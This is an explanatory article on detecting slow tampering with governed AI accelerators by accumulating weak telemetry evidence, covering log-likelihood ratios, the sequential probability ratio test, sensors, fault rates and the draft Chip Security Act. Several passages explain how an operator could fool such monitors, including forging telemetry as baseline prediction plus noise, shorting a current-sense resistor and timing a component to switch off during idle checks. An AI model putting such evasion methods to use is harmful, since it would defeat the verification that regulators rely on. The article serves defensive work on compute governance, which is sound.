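# Detecting slow tampering with AI chips by accumulating weak evidence over time

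## Why one reading is not enough to show tampering

Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for spotting a change in a stream of measurements while they are still coming in. Its methods add up small deviations that mean little alone, and raise an alarm when the total becomes too large to be chance. Statisticians developed the main methods for wartime testing and factory inspection, and nuclear inspectors and server operators later adopted them. The same methods could be used to look for signs of tampering in AI accelerators, the specialised processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) on which companies train and run AI models.

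Tampering matters because AI chips are now subject to rules. An exporter may need a government licence to ship one abroad, and the application names a place and a user. A future treaty might limit what a country's chips compute. A *governed chip* is an accelerator whose location, use or integrity is subject to a rule that someone must verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating hardware rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need big, power-hungry installations that are hard to hide, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and a chip's arithmetic operations can be counted.

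Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify where a chip ended up after its sale and who is using it, but provide no way to do so. Whatever is used for that verification will usually sit in a building that belongs to the party being monitored, who has the tools, time and privacy to tamper with it.

Tampering with a governed chip means changing its hardware or software so that the rule stops working or the verifier stops seeing what happens. An attacker might open the server's enclosure to get at the board, alter the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip), or add or replace a component, for instance by fitting a small circuit between the chip and its network port. Some tampering leaves an obvious trace, such as a chip that drops offline for a day. A careful attacker would aim for a change whose only outward sign is a slight and lasting difference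 in how the chip runs.

### The case for tamper evidence

Preventing all of this would be better than detecting it, but no one knows how. Ansari, a computer engineer, sorted the published proposals into 20 mechanisms, grouped by whether they monitor computing, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it. Ansari rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. The most deployable mechanisms are fairly crude, such as cloud providers' billing records and coarse monitoring of a site's power consumption. The mechanisms that a treaty would most need, including on-chip metering and limits built into the hardware, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

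Metering illustrates why prevention is hard. One design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off essential logic. The blocks provide redundancy but lie exposed on the chip's surface, with no single boundary protecting them. A second design puts enforcement into one extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to harden but gives an attacker a single point to defeat. The cheapest option adapts the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are open to firmware and were designed for debugging.

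In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view while studying how to verify treaties. They describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They expect the technical layers to be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and they list the tamper-proof server enclosure among the unsolved problems.

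Ansari argues that governance hardware should give up on absolute tamper-proofing and aim for a lower standard, the kind of tamper-evident assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency provides. The agency checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, but it does not make diversion physically impossible. Anyone with pliers can cut one of its seals. The seal works because an inspector will later find the cut and the state wants to avoid the consequences. Likewise, a tamper-evident chip does not have to withstand every attack, as long as a successful attack leaves a mark that the verifier finds in time to act.

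Tamper evidence is more useful against some attackers than others, which is why Ansari's threat analysis separates companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Tamper evidence should deter a cloud company that wants its next shipment of chips, or a government that wants to stay inside an agreement. It does little to deter a smuggler who already has the hardware and never needs to deal with the seller again. It also fails if nobody checks for it. Measurements can arrive every minute, so they are an attractive way to cover the time between inspectors' occasional visits.

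### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon put a version of this into law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and most of it concerns smuggling. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require location verification for advanced AI chips that leave the country. Acceptable methods would include on-site audits, certificates from a US-headquartered operator that keeps control of the chips, and "pings", which are signals exchanged with a trusted server that help establish where a chip is.

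Besides its provisions on location, the draft would require a licence holder who obtains "credible information" that someone has tampered with a chip, or tried to, to report it promptly to the Commerce Department. Tampering includes efforts to spoof or falsify a security mechanism. The draft does not define "credible". A broken seal would presumably qualify, but whether three weeks of power readings that run a fraction of a percent high would qualify is a statistical question.

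A June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), softened the reporting duty. The final regulation "may include" a reporting requirement, and it would have to allow reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before a report is due. That allowance looks like a concession that the mechanisms will sometimes misfire. Neither text directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or anything else that may hinder the chip's function, so both lean towards detection. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, reasonably points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls the audits "periodic" but does not require them to be random, so an operator could clear up before the auditors arrive.

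The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to advance the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill has moved slowly since. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it that March, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster has since disclosed that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

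By November, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and expects the text of the package within days. Faisal also reports that Nvidia will require some cloud customers abroad to adopt its telemetry service, Fleet Intelligence. As of 5 December the act is not law. An advocate interviewed for Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least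 a couple of the pending chip measures pass at up to 65%.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would add work for about ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. This matters for the design of a monitor, because ten people who also have regulations to write and licences to process cannot look into many alarms.

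### What a single reading is worth

A monitor can fail by raising an alarm on an untampered chip (a *false alarm*) or by raising none on a tampered chip (a *missed detection*). Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Any serious proposal should therefore give both rates, but they are often missing. Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate even for the related task of recognising AI training from power consumption.

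A chip or its server regularly reports measurements such as power, temperature, clock speed and error counts, which are called *telemetry*. A *baseline* is a model of how an untampered chip's readings behave. Suppose the baseline predicts a power draw of 600 watts for the present workload, and normal readings scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of 10 watts. The *residual* is the reading minus the prediction, divided by the standard deviation, so a reading of 612 watts has a residual of 1.2. If someone then adds a component that draws one extra watt, the residuals scatter as before, but their mean moves from 0 to 0.1. This change in the mean, in standard deviations per reading, is the *shift*, written d.

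What does one residual x contribute to the case for tampering? The natural measure is the *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is under tampering than under normal operation. If residuals follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the two probability densities are

normal operation: f₀(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π)

tampering: f₁(x) = e^(−(x − d)²/2) / √(2π)

Dividing the second by the first cancels the square roots, and taking the natural logarithm leaves

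log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] = x²/2 − (x − d)²/2 = d·x − d²/2.

A positive log-likelihood ratio favours tampering and a negative one favours normal operation. On an untampered chip, x averages 0, so the ratio averages −d²/2. On a tampered chip, x averages d, so the ratio averages d·d − d²/2 = +d²/2. The average therefore has the correct sign in both cases. The ratio's standard deviation is d in both cases, because x has a standard deviation of 1.

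For the one-watt component, d = 0.1, so each reading adds 0.1·x − 0.005 to the log-likelihood ratio. This contribution averages +0.005 with tampering and −0.005 without it, but its standard deviation is 0.1, twenty times the size of either mean. Even a rare, high reading is weak evidence, because a residual of 3 has a log-likelihood ratio of only 0.295, making it 1.34 times as probable under tampering as without it. An untampered chip produces residuals of 3 or more about once in 740 readings.

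An alarm based on single readings performs badly. If it goes off at any residual above 3, it has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm per reading and catches only 0.187% of the readings from a tampered chip. With 100,000 chips reporting once a minute, that is about 135 false alarms a minute. No threshold does much better than chance. The sum of the two error rates is lowest at a threshold of 0.05, where each is 48%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

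### What many readings are worth

If readings are independent, the probability of seeing them all is the product of their separate probabilities, and so their log-likelihood ratios add. After n readings the total is

d·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − n·d²/2.

After n readings, the summed log-likelihood ratio has a mean of n·d²/2 on a tampered chip and −n·d²/2 on an untampered one. Its standard deviation is d·√n in both cases. Because n grows faster than √n, the two cases eventually separate however small d is. The table gives the numbers for d = 0.1. Its last column assumes a test that collects n readings and decides once, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

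| Independent readings (n) | Mean evidence on a tampered chip (n·d²/2) | Scatter (d·√n) | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.2 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 6.3 | 0.06% |

Total evidence of 10 means that the readings are about 22,000 times as probable under tampering as under normal operation. At one independent reading a minute, 4,000 readings take less than three days, so a signal that is useless in a single reading can become close to conclusive in that time. What an alarm then means still depends on how rare real tampering is.

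The number of readings needed rises steeply as the shift gets smaller, because the evidence depends on the square of the shift. If an attacker cuts the extra draw from one watt to a tenth of a watt, d falls to 0.01, and the verifier needs 200,000 readings, or 139 days at one a minute, to expect evidence of 10. In theory, enough readings will reveal any shift, however small. It is an open question whether, in practice, combining many weak signals can keep false alarms low without missing slow or persistent tampering. The arithmetic above shows that it can under three conditions, but all three are hard to meet with real chips.

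Readings taken a few seconds apart are not independent. They come from the same job in the same room, so an unusually high one tends to follow another. If each residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, fading geometrically over longer gaps, then 2,000 readings carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. If a monitor's designer ignored this correlation and aimed for a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, the actual probability would be about 24%.

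The baseline must also be accurate and fitted before any tampering. If it predicts one watt too little for a particular chip, that chip's residuals have a mean of 0.1 even though nobody has tampered with it, and apparent evidence of tampering accumulates just as in the table. A *systematic error* like this stays the same from reading to reading, so it does not average out, and more data only strengthens the wrong conclusion. If the baseline is instead fitted after someone has tampered with the chip, it includes the shift, and the residuals continue to look normal.

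Finally, the readings must be genuine. An attacker who controls the firmware may be able to report whatever power figures the baseline predicts, and accumulating those false readings would not reveal the tampering. *Attestation*, a signed report from the chip that its firmware and configuration match known-good values, makes this harder, but it may not reveal a component soldered on beside the chip. The analog sensors that Baker and colleagues discuss would measure power from outside the chip, without relying on its firmware, but they would need protection too.

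## Choosing the measurements and building a baseline

A monitor's speed in reaching a conclusion depends mostly on what it measures. The evidence in each reading grows with the square of the shift that tampering causes, so a measurement that shifts twice as far needs only a quarter as many readings. The readings must also come from somewhere the attacker cannot write to. AI chips already report dozens of measurements, but engineers chose them to keep data centres running, and few of them shift much under tampering or are protected from the attacker.

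### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows what readings a verifier could get from today's chips. It is a free monitoring service for owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre hardware. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has released the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a server's settings.

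Some of the data describes the machine and rarely changes. This includes each GPU's serial number, its driver and firmware versions, the server's public IP address and the time the server last started. The rest is telemetry, and the fields in Nvidia's documentation include clock speeds, time spent slowed down by heat or a power limit, temperature, power draw, and how busy the arithmetic units and memory are.

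Several more fields count errors. GPU memory carries extra check bits that let the chip correct one wrong bit, or detect two wrong bits without correcting them. The agent counts both kinds of error, along with *row remaps*, in which the chip swaps a faulty row of memory for a spare. It also counts replays, or resent packets, on PCIe, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server, and on NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other. It counts XID faults too, which are numbered reports that Nvidia's driver writes when something serious goes wrong, such as a GPU dropping off the PCIe bus.

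Nvidia explains each telemetry field in terms of maintenance, not tampering. For instance, sustained growth in PCIe replays suggests a problem with a cable, riser card or motherboard. But a circuit that someone has spliced into the same connection could plausibly increase replays too, since it adds contacts and lengthens the signal's path. The table extends this reasoning to other attacks, though its pairings are educated guesses, not measurements.

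| What the attacker does | Readings that could move | Harmless causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Splices a circuit into the PCIe connection | PCIe replays, transfer rates | Loose riser card, bad cable |
| Alters the GPU's firmware | Firmware version, clocks, power limit | Official update |
| Opens the server and refits the cooler | Last start time, temperature at a given power | Repairs, dust, a failing fan |
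| Adds a component that draws power from the GPU board | Power at a given workload | Ageing, sensor error |
| Swaps the GPU for another | Serial number, lifetime error counts | Warranty replacement |
| Moves the server to another site | Public IP address, temperatures | Permitted relocation |

Some of these checks don't require accumulating evidence. A GPU's lifetime count of memory errors can only rise, so if it falls from 400 to 12, either the counter was cleared or the GPU was replaced. Accumulation is useful for readings that fluctuate, mainly power, temperature, corrected errors and replays.

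A sensor's location also affects which tampering it can detect. The power field covers only the GPU, so a parasitic circuit that draws its electricity from elsewhere in the server would leave that field unchanged, however many readings a verifier collected. A meter on the server's supply would include the circuit's power, but an extra watt is much harder to detect in a machine that draws around 10,000 watts.

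The service is also voluntary. Nvidia first announced it as opt-in and customer-installed, with telemetry that is "customer managed and customizable". That suits maintenance, where the customer has good reason to want good data. In verification, the customer is the one being checked and could leave a chip out or stop the agent for an afternoon. Even if Nvidia requires some cloud customers abroad to adopt the service, as it does according to one report, a verifier would need a rule for treating gaps in the data as evidence.

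### Sensors built to detect tampering

The simplest purpose-built sensor is a switch under the server's lid. A better one is a mesh of fine conductive tracks around the electronics, which a drill or blade is likely to break. Both give close to a yes-or-no answer, so one reading can be enough. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a study of hardware that would let AI developers prove what they are computing, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a tamper-evident enclosure around the accelerator. Their design goals include rare false alarms, but they do not specify a rate.

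Other sensors give a continuous signal, so the mathematics of small shifts applies to them. One option is to measure the board's electrical impedance, its opposition to alternating current. The sensor sends a signal into the network of wires and capacitors that powers the chip and measures the response at many frequencies. According to *ChipletQuake* (2025), the voltage regulator and the parts on the board dominate the response at low frequencies, while structures in the package and the chip dominate at high ones. The frequency at which the response changes is therefore a clue to where the change occurred.

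Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing*, tried this on small development boards. Removing 470-nanofarad capacitors changed the impedance at 1.57 kilohertz, removing 47-nanofarad ones changed it at about 40 megahertz, and bypassing a resistor changed it at 588 megahertz. The sensor also responded to a slightly polished chip package and to an electromagnetic probe resting on one. Detecting such a probe matters because it can pick up secrets from a chip's electromagnetic emissions without any electrical contact. A verifier could also record these emissions as another measurement of how the chip is running. The tests covered only a few boards, all far simpler than a GPU server, and did not establish a false-alarm rate.

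Mosavirik and colleagues could tell apart two groups of ten genuine boards of the same model because of variation in manufacturing. Each board therefore needs its own reference, measured while the board is still in trusted hands. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) treats this dependence on known-good samples as a serious drawback, although it describes the alternatives, such as X-rays and visual inspection, as mostly costly and hard to scale.

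Radio can cover a whole enclosure. One antenna inside the case transmits, another receives, and the received signal depends on how the waves bounce off everything inside. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a ten-day test in a running server, in which a robot repeatedly pushed a one-millimetre needle four centimetres into the case while the processor cycled between idle and full load about every three hours. The readings rose and fell with the load, which partly masked the needle. The researchers then recorded 300 responses under random load with no needle present, and ignored the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most. After that, readings with and without the needle overlapped only slightly and only at some times, but the system could not detect the needle at those times. In this test, the system also covered only part of the case, because little of the signal reached some regions.

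*Anti-Tamper Radio* models each measurement as the true response plus two kinds of noise. Receiver noise averages to zero, so taking more readings reduces its effect. Noise from fans, vibration and thermal expansion may drift, and that drift can build up in the total just as the effect of tampering would.

Kortz, Staat and colleagues (2025) also list environmental noise as a main obstacle to this kind of sensor, because it limits reliability. The other two obstacles they name are that an attacker may be able to manipulate the radio signal and that regulations restrict what the sensor may transmit.

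A different approach is to count events inside the accelerator as it computes. In *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025) propose SAMURAI, a system that adds counters for quantities such as the number of operations and the share of zeros in each layer of a neural network. A small machine-learning model on the same chip checks the counts for unusual patterns. They tested the system on image-recognition networks, using normal pictures and copies that an algorithm had altered just enough to fool the network. Six kinds of detector distinguished the altered pictures from the normal ones with accuracies between 0.90 and 0.98, and the detector took up 3.9% to 20.7% of the total processing time.

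SAMURAI is promising for noticing subtle changes in a computation, but the changes in this study came from doctored images. A spliced circuit that did not change the computation might not affect the counters. The study also reports accuracy on a test set, not the number of false alarms over time. If a 97% accurate detector errs at the same rate on normal and altered inputs, it raises a false alarm on 3% of normal ones. Checking a chip once a minute would then produce about 43 false alarms a day.

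### How often harmless faults move the same readings

AI hardware fails often, and failures change the values of many fields in the table above. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. GPU memory was the largest single source, at 22.9%, followed by PCIe devices at 18.0%, and a tamper monitor would probably track error counts for both. For training on 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives an interval of 18 minutes between failures, or 80 failures a day. The ten or so officials who might one day enforce the Chip Security Act could not investigate even a small fraction of those.

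Errors that do not interrupt anything are far more common. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a two-year Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators, which found an average of 35 memory errors per device per month. Later generations of memory correct many errors internally, before outside counters can register them, so one chip model's expected error count may be useless for the next.

Averages can also mislead, because a few bad chips can produce most of the errors. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, collected 63,253 errors over two and a half years from the A40 and A100 GPUs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. On average, a server had an NVLink error about every 59 days (1,415 hours). But 61% of all errors were memory errors that the hardware failed to contain, and one GPU produced 99% of those. One such error lasted 17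 days and generated over a million log entries.

Some chips fail gradually, in a way that can look like a slow attack. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, with 17 recorded failures. One GPU remapped memory rows slowly at first and then much faster, reaching 254 remapped rows without producing an XID fault. Operators replaced it when the server no longer detected it. A monitor that accumulated evidence from row remaps would have raised an alarm well before then. The alarm would have correctly signaled a change in the GPU, but it would have been a mistake to attribute that change to an attacker.

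XID faults are of little use for detecting slow tampering, because the driver records them only after the GPU has halted. Lablup searched 751 metrics for earlier signs of ten failures and found none that stood out consistently. Some faults produce no XID code. For example, a PCIe link that falls back to a lower speed shows up only as reduced bandwidth, which a clumsily spliced circuit might also cause.

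The most useful evidence on false alarms comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, trained a system to predict four kinds of GPU fault from telemetry and repair tickets. The results varied widely by fault:

| Fault | Faults that the system predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 80% | 63% |
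| Unknown power error | 70% | 22% |
| Failed memory-row remap | 42% | 61% |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 33% | 67% |

ByteDance then ran a stricter version, for remapping failures alone, on more than 10,000 GPUs for a month. Engineers confirmed 40 of its 50 alerts. That is at most one false alarm per 1,000 GPU-months (about 83 years of operation for a single GPU), so telemetry from a working data centre can support a very low false-alarm rate. ByteDance kept its total number of failures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many the system missed.

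Detecting tampering would be harder than predicting failures. Sun and colleagues had repair tickets to learn from, but no comparable collection of tampered chips is available. Correctly predicting that a GPU will fail would also count as a false alarm when looking for tampering. By that standard, all 50 of ByteDance's alerts were presumably false, and the same rate across 100,000 chips would mean up to 500 alerts a month.

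### Turning a reading into a residual

Even without faults, changes in workload move most readings far more than an attacker would. A busy GPU may draw ten times as much power as an idle one. The baseline has to account for the workload, so that the difference between actual and expected readings is small and averages zero on an untampered chip. Sun Microsystems did this for its servers by predicting each sensor's reading from those of other sensors.

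Here is an invented but realistic example for a GPU with a 700-watt limit. Let u be the share of time that its cores are busy, f the clock speed in gigahertz and T the temperature in degrees Celsius. Suppose that the baseline is

predicted power = 80 + 320·u·f + 2·(T − 60) watts.

The first term is the power the chip draws when idle at 60 degrees. The second reflects the energy used in each clock cycle of work, so it depends on how busy the cores are and how fast they run. The third accounts for the extra current that transistors leak when warm. The table shows how four readings convert to residuals, starting with the 612-watt reading from the earlier example.

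| Busy share (u) | Clock (f) | Temperature (T) | Predicted | Measured | Difference | Normal spread | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.75 GHz | 68 °C | 600 W | 612 W | +12 W | 10 W | +1.2 |
| 0.50 | 1.80 GHz | 60 °C | 368 W | 362 W | −6 W | 10 W | −0.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.85 GHz | 72 °C | 696 W | 699 W | +3 W | 10 W | +0.3 |
| 0 | 0.35 GHz | 52 °C | 64 W | 66 W | +2 W | 2 W | +1.0 |

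The measured power varies by more than 600 watts, but the residuals all lie between −0.6 and +1.2. The numbers 80, 320 and 2 would come from a regression that minimizes the squared differences over a period when the chip is known to be clean. The normal spread is the standard deviation of the differences on clean readings not used in the regression. Calculating it from the same readings as the fit would make the baseline look more accurate than it is.

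The last row is for an idle chip, whose power is much easier to predict. The spread in this example is 2 watts, compared with 10 for a busy chip, so a hidden component that draws one extra watt produces a shift of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and each reading provides 25 times as much evidence. Reaching an expected total of 10 takes 2,000 independent readings from a busy chip but only 80 from an idle one. A verifier might therefore ask for a few scheduled idle periods. An attacker who knew about them could design the component to switch off at those times, though this would complicate the attack.

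The baseline can also predict power more accurately by including how busy the matrix-arithmetic units and the memory are, which Nvidia reports as separate measurements. If this halved the spread of the prediction errors from 10 watts to 5, the monitor would need a quarter as many readings.

But a predictor can also hide the tampering. If each extra watt warms the chip by 0.07 degrees, the formula's prediction rises by 0.14 watts, and 14% of the shift disappears from the residual. The problem is worse if an operator secretly runs forbidden computations, because these raise the busy share as well as the power. The baseline then predicts the extra power, and the residual stays near zero. To catch this, a verifier would have to leave out the busy share and predict power from the operator's declared job.

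The baseline also has an error. Two weeks of readings at one a minute is 20,160 readings, but if neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, they are equivalent to only about 1,060 independent readings. With a spread of 10 watts, the baseline's average level is then uncertain by 10/√1,060, or about 0.3 watts. This is tolerable when looking for an extra watt, but far too large when looking for a tenth of a watt. The error will grow once ageing and software updates start to move the baseline.

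Sun and colleagues found that some counters were missing for days at a time. They filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, and kept a record of how much was missing. That is reasonable for predicting faults, but a tamper monitor should not count estimated readings as evidence. It should leave them out and log the gap.

Error counts need a different formula. If errors arrive independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its expected value. At Huawei's average of 35 a month, the standard deviation is 5.9, so a month with 47 errors has a residual of (47 − 35)/5.9, or about 2. Real errors come in bursts, so this formula greatly understates the variation. Cui and colleagues merged identical errors from the same GPU that came within five seconds of each other. A designer could go further and count only the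 days with at least one error, which discards some information but prevents one burst from dominating the total.

### Who can write the data

All of this assumes that the readings are real. A power reading starts at a sensor and passes through the GPU's firmware, Nvidia's driver and the agent before it reaches the cloud. The server's operator controls the software on it, including the driver and the agent. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone with such control can easily modify or replace software. Because the agent is open source, an attacker can also see the exact format the cloud service expects.

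An attacker could easily fake convincing readings by taking the baseline's prediction for the current workload and adding random noise with the normal spread. The residuals would then look just like those of an untampered chip. After 2,000 fake readings, the log-likelihood ratio for a shift of 0.1 would total about −10, which would be very strong evidence of normal operation if the readings were real.

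Attestation protects some of the data. The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration, signs the measurements with a certificate held on the device and sends them to a remote Nvidia service. The service compares them with known-good values and returns pass or fail. Nvidia runs this check daily or on demand. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence also supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation.

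Nvidia describes the chip as signing only one field, a daily yes or no. Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory errors, PCIe replays, NVLink errors and XID counts reach the cloud through host software, as do the driver version, IP address and last start time. The operator can therefore rewrite the fields that a monitor would accumulate.

One remedy would be for the GPU's firmware to also sign the telemetry, including a fresh number from the verifier each time so that an attacker could not replay old readings. Attestation would confirm that the signing firmware was genuine. Petrie and Aarne note that firmware is better protected than software, since a chip with secure boot runs only code that the manufacturer has signed, but that physical attacks can still defeat this protection. SAMURAI's design instead avoids the host by analysing the counters on the chip itself, though its alerts would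 still need a signature to reach an outside verifier safely.

A signature proves only that nobody changed a number after the chip signed it. An attacker could still make the sensor give a false reading. Electronics commonly measure current by the small voltage across a resistor, and soldering a wire across that resistor makes the reading too low. Mosavirik and colleagues' bypassed resistor was a change of this kind, so an impedance sensor might detect the wire.

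The other remedy is a separate device that the verifier trusts. Petrie and Aarne discuss retrofitting a processor that measures the accelerator from outside, and mention a prototype that measures power. A retrofit would be much quicker to deploy than new chips, which they estimate would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. But an attacker could more easily disconnect it from the accelerator. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with instruments they leave running unattended. Idaho National Laboratory describes signal integrity and data validity as long-standing challenges for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and has studied whether electrical noise can reveal tampering between a radiation detector and its electronics.

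## Deciding between normal and tampered: the sequential probability ratio test

A verifier with trustworthy residuals still has to decide when it has enough evidence. Collecting a fixed number of readings before deciding, as in the earlier example, wastes effort if the first few hundred are enough to decide. The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) checks the accumulated evidence after every reading and stops as soon as it is strong enough to conclude that the chip is normal or tampered with.

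Inspectors already used a crude form of this idea, testing a second sample of items only if the first gave an unclear result. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the general theory during the Second World War for testing military equipment. He published it in a statistics journal as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). The US government also issued the text as a report, which a library catalogue lists as "no longer restricted".

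### The two limits

The designer first chooses three numbers: the shift d that the test should detect, the acceptable probability α of a false alarm, and the acceptable probability β of a missed detection. The total starts at zero, and each residual x adds its log-likelihood ratio, d·x − d²/2. The test continues until the total reaches one of two limits:

upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α), where the verdict is "tampered"

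lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α)), where the verdict is "normal"

To see why these limits control the error rates, consider every sequence of readings that would end the test at the upper limit. The total is then at least ln((1 − β)/α), so each of these sequences is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable on a tampered chip as on an untampered one. The same must be true of all the sequences together:

P("tampered" on a tampered chip) ≥ ((1 − β)/α) × P("tampered" on an untampered chip).

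The left side is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The false-alarm probability therefore cannot exceed α/(1 − β), which is barely more than α when β is small. By the same argument at the lower limit, the probability of a missed detection cannot exceed β/(1 − α).

These bounds hold however long the test runs, even though checking data repeatedly usually produces extra false alarms. An inspector who applied an ordinary 0.1% test after every reading, and stopped at the first positive result, would eventually flag every chip as tampered. The bounds do not require normally distributed readings, but they do require correct log-likelihood ratios. The formula d·x − d²/2 is correct only for independent, normally distributed residuals with a standard deviation of 1.

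### A worked example

Suppose a verifier accepts a false-alarm probability of 0.001 and a missed-detection probability of 0.01, and wants to detect a shift of 0.2. For a busy GPU whose power readings have a normal spread of 10 watts, that is two extra watts. The upper limit is ln(0.99/0.001) = 6.90, the lower limit is ln(0.01/0.999) = −4.60, and each reading adds 0.2x − 0.02 to the total, where x is the reading's residual. The three busy-chip residuals calculated earlier, +1.2, −0.6 and +0.3, would take the total to 0.22, then 0.08, then 0.12. This is still far from both limits, so the verifier would keep taking readings.

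The average number of readings in a test is the average final total divided by the average change per reading. On a tampered chip, 99% of runs end near 6.90 and 1% near −4.60, for an average of 6.78. Each reading adds 0.02 on average, so a run takes about 340 readings. On an untampered chip, the average final total is −4.59 and each reading subtracts 0.02 on average, so a run takes about 230 readings.

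A fixed-size test with the same error rates always needs (3.09 + 2.33)²/0.2², or about 730 readings. A normal distribution has 0.1% of its area beyond 3.09 standard deviations and 1% beyond 2.33. At one independent reading a minute, the SPRT takes on average a little under six hours to catch a tampered chip and under four to clear an untampered one, compared with twelve for the fixed-size test.

Cutting the false-alarm rate α tenfold, to 0.0001, raises the upper limit by 2.3 and adds only about 115 readings to the average run on a tampered chip.

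Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer readings on average than the sequential probability ratio test. This holds for both tampered and untampered chips, provided that readings are independent. An individual run can still be long. In the example, about 4% of runs on tampered chips and 1% on untampered ones would last longer than the fixed-size test's 730 readings. An inspector with limited time would want a maximum number of readings and a rule for what to conclude on reaching it, though this would make the test somewhat less accurate.

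The optimality result also covers only the two cases the designer specified, which here are no shift and a shift of 0.2. An attacker could choose a different shift, and the table shows how the same test performs when that happens.

| True shift | Chance of a "tampered" verdict | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 230 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 430 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 790 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 340 |
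| 0.4 | More than 99.9% | 115 |

The test is slowest when the true shift is halfway between the two cases, because the readings then favor neither case on average. There it needs more readings on average than the fixed-size test. If the shift is smaller than that, the test usually classifies a tampered chip as normal. This happens 97% of the time when an attacker adds half a watt instead of two. The verifier could design the test for a shift of 0.05, but it would then need 16 times as many readings, which would take nearly four days on average for a tampered chip.

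The 0.05 row also describes an untampered chip whose baseline is half a watt too low. Its false-alarm probability is 3%, about thirty times what the designer intended. The test detects only increases in the power reading. Tampering that lowered the reading, such as soldering a wire across the current sensor, would produce a "normal" verdict even faster than an untampered chip does, so the verifier would need a second test for decreases.

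### Audits and continuous monitoring

The SPRT is suited to testing whether someone has already tampered with a chip. An inspector could pick a server at a data centre, run a known workload on it and take readings until the test reached a verdict. A manufacturer could do the same with a chip just returned for repair. In both cases the chip's condition stays the same throughout the test, which the SPRT assumes. The test would suit the on-site audits in the draft Chip Security Act.

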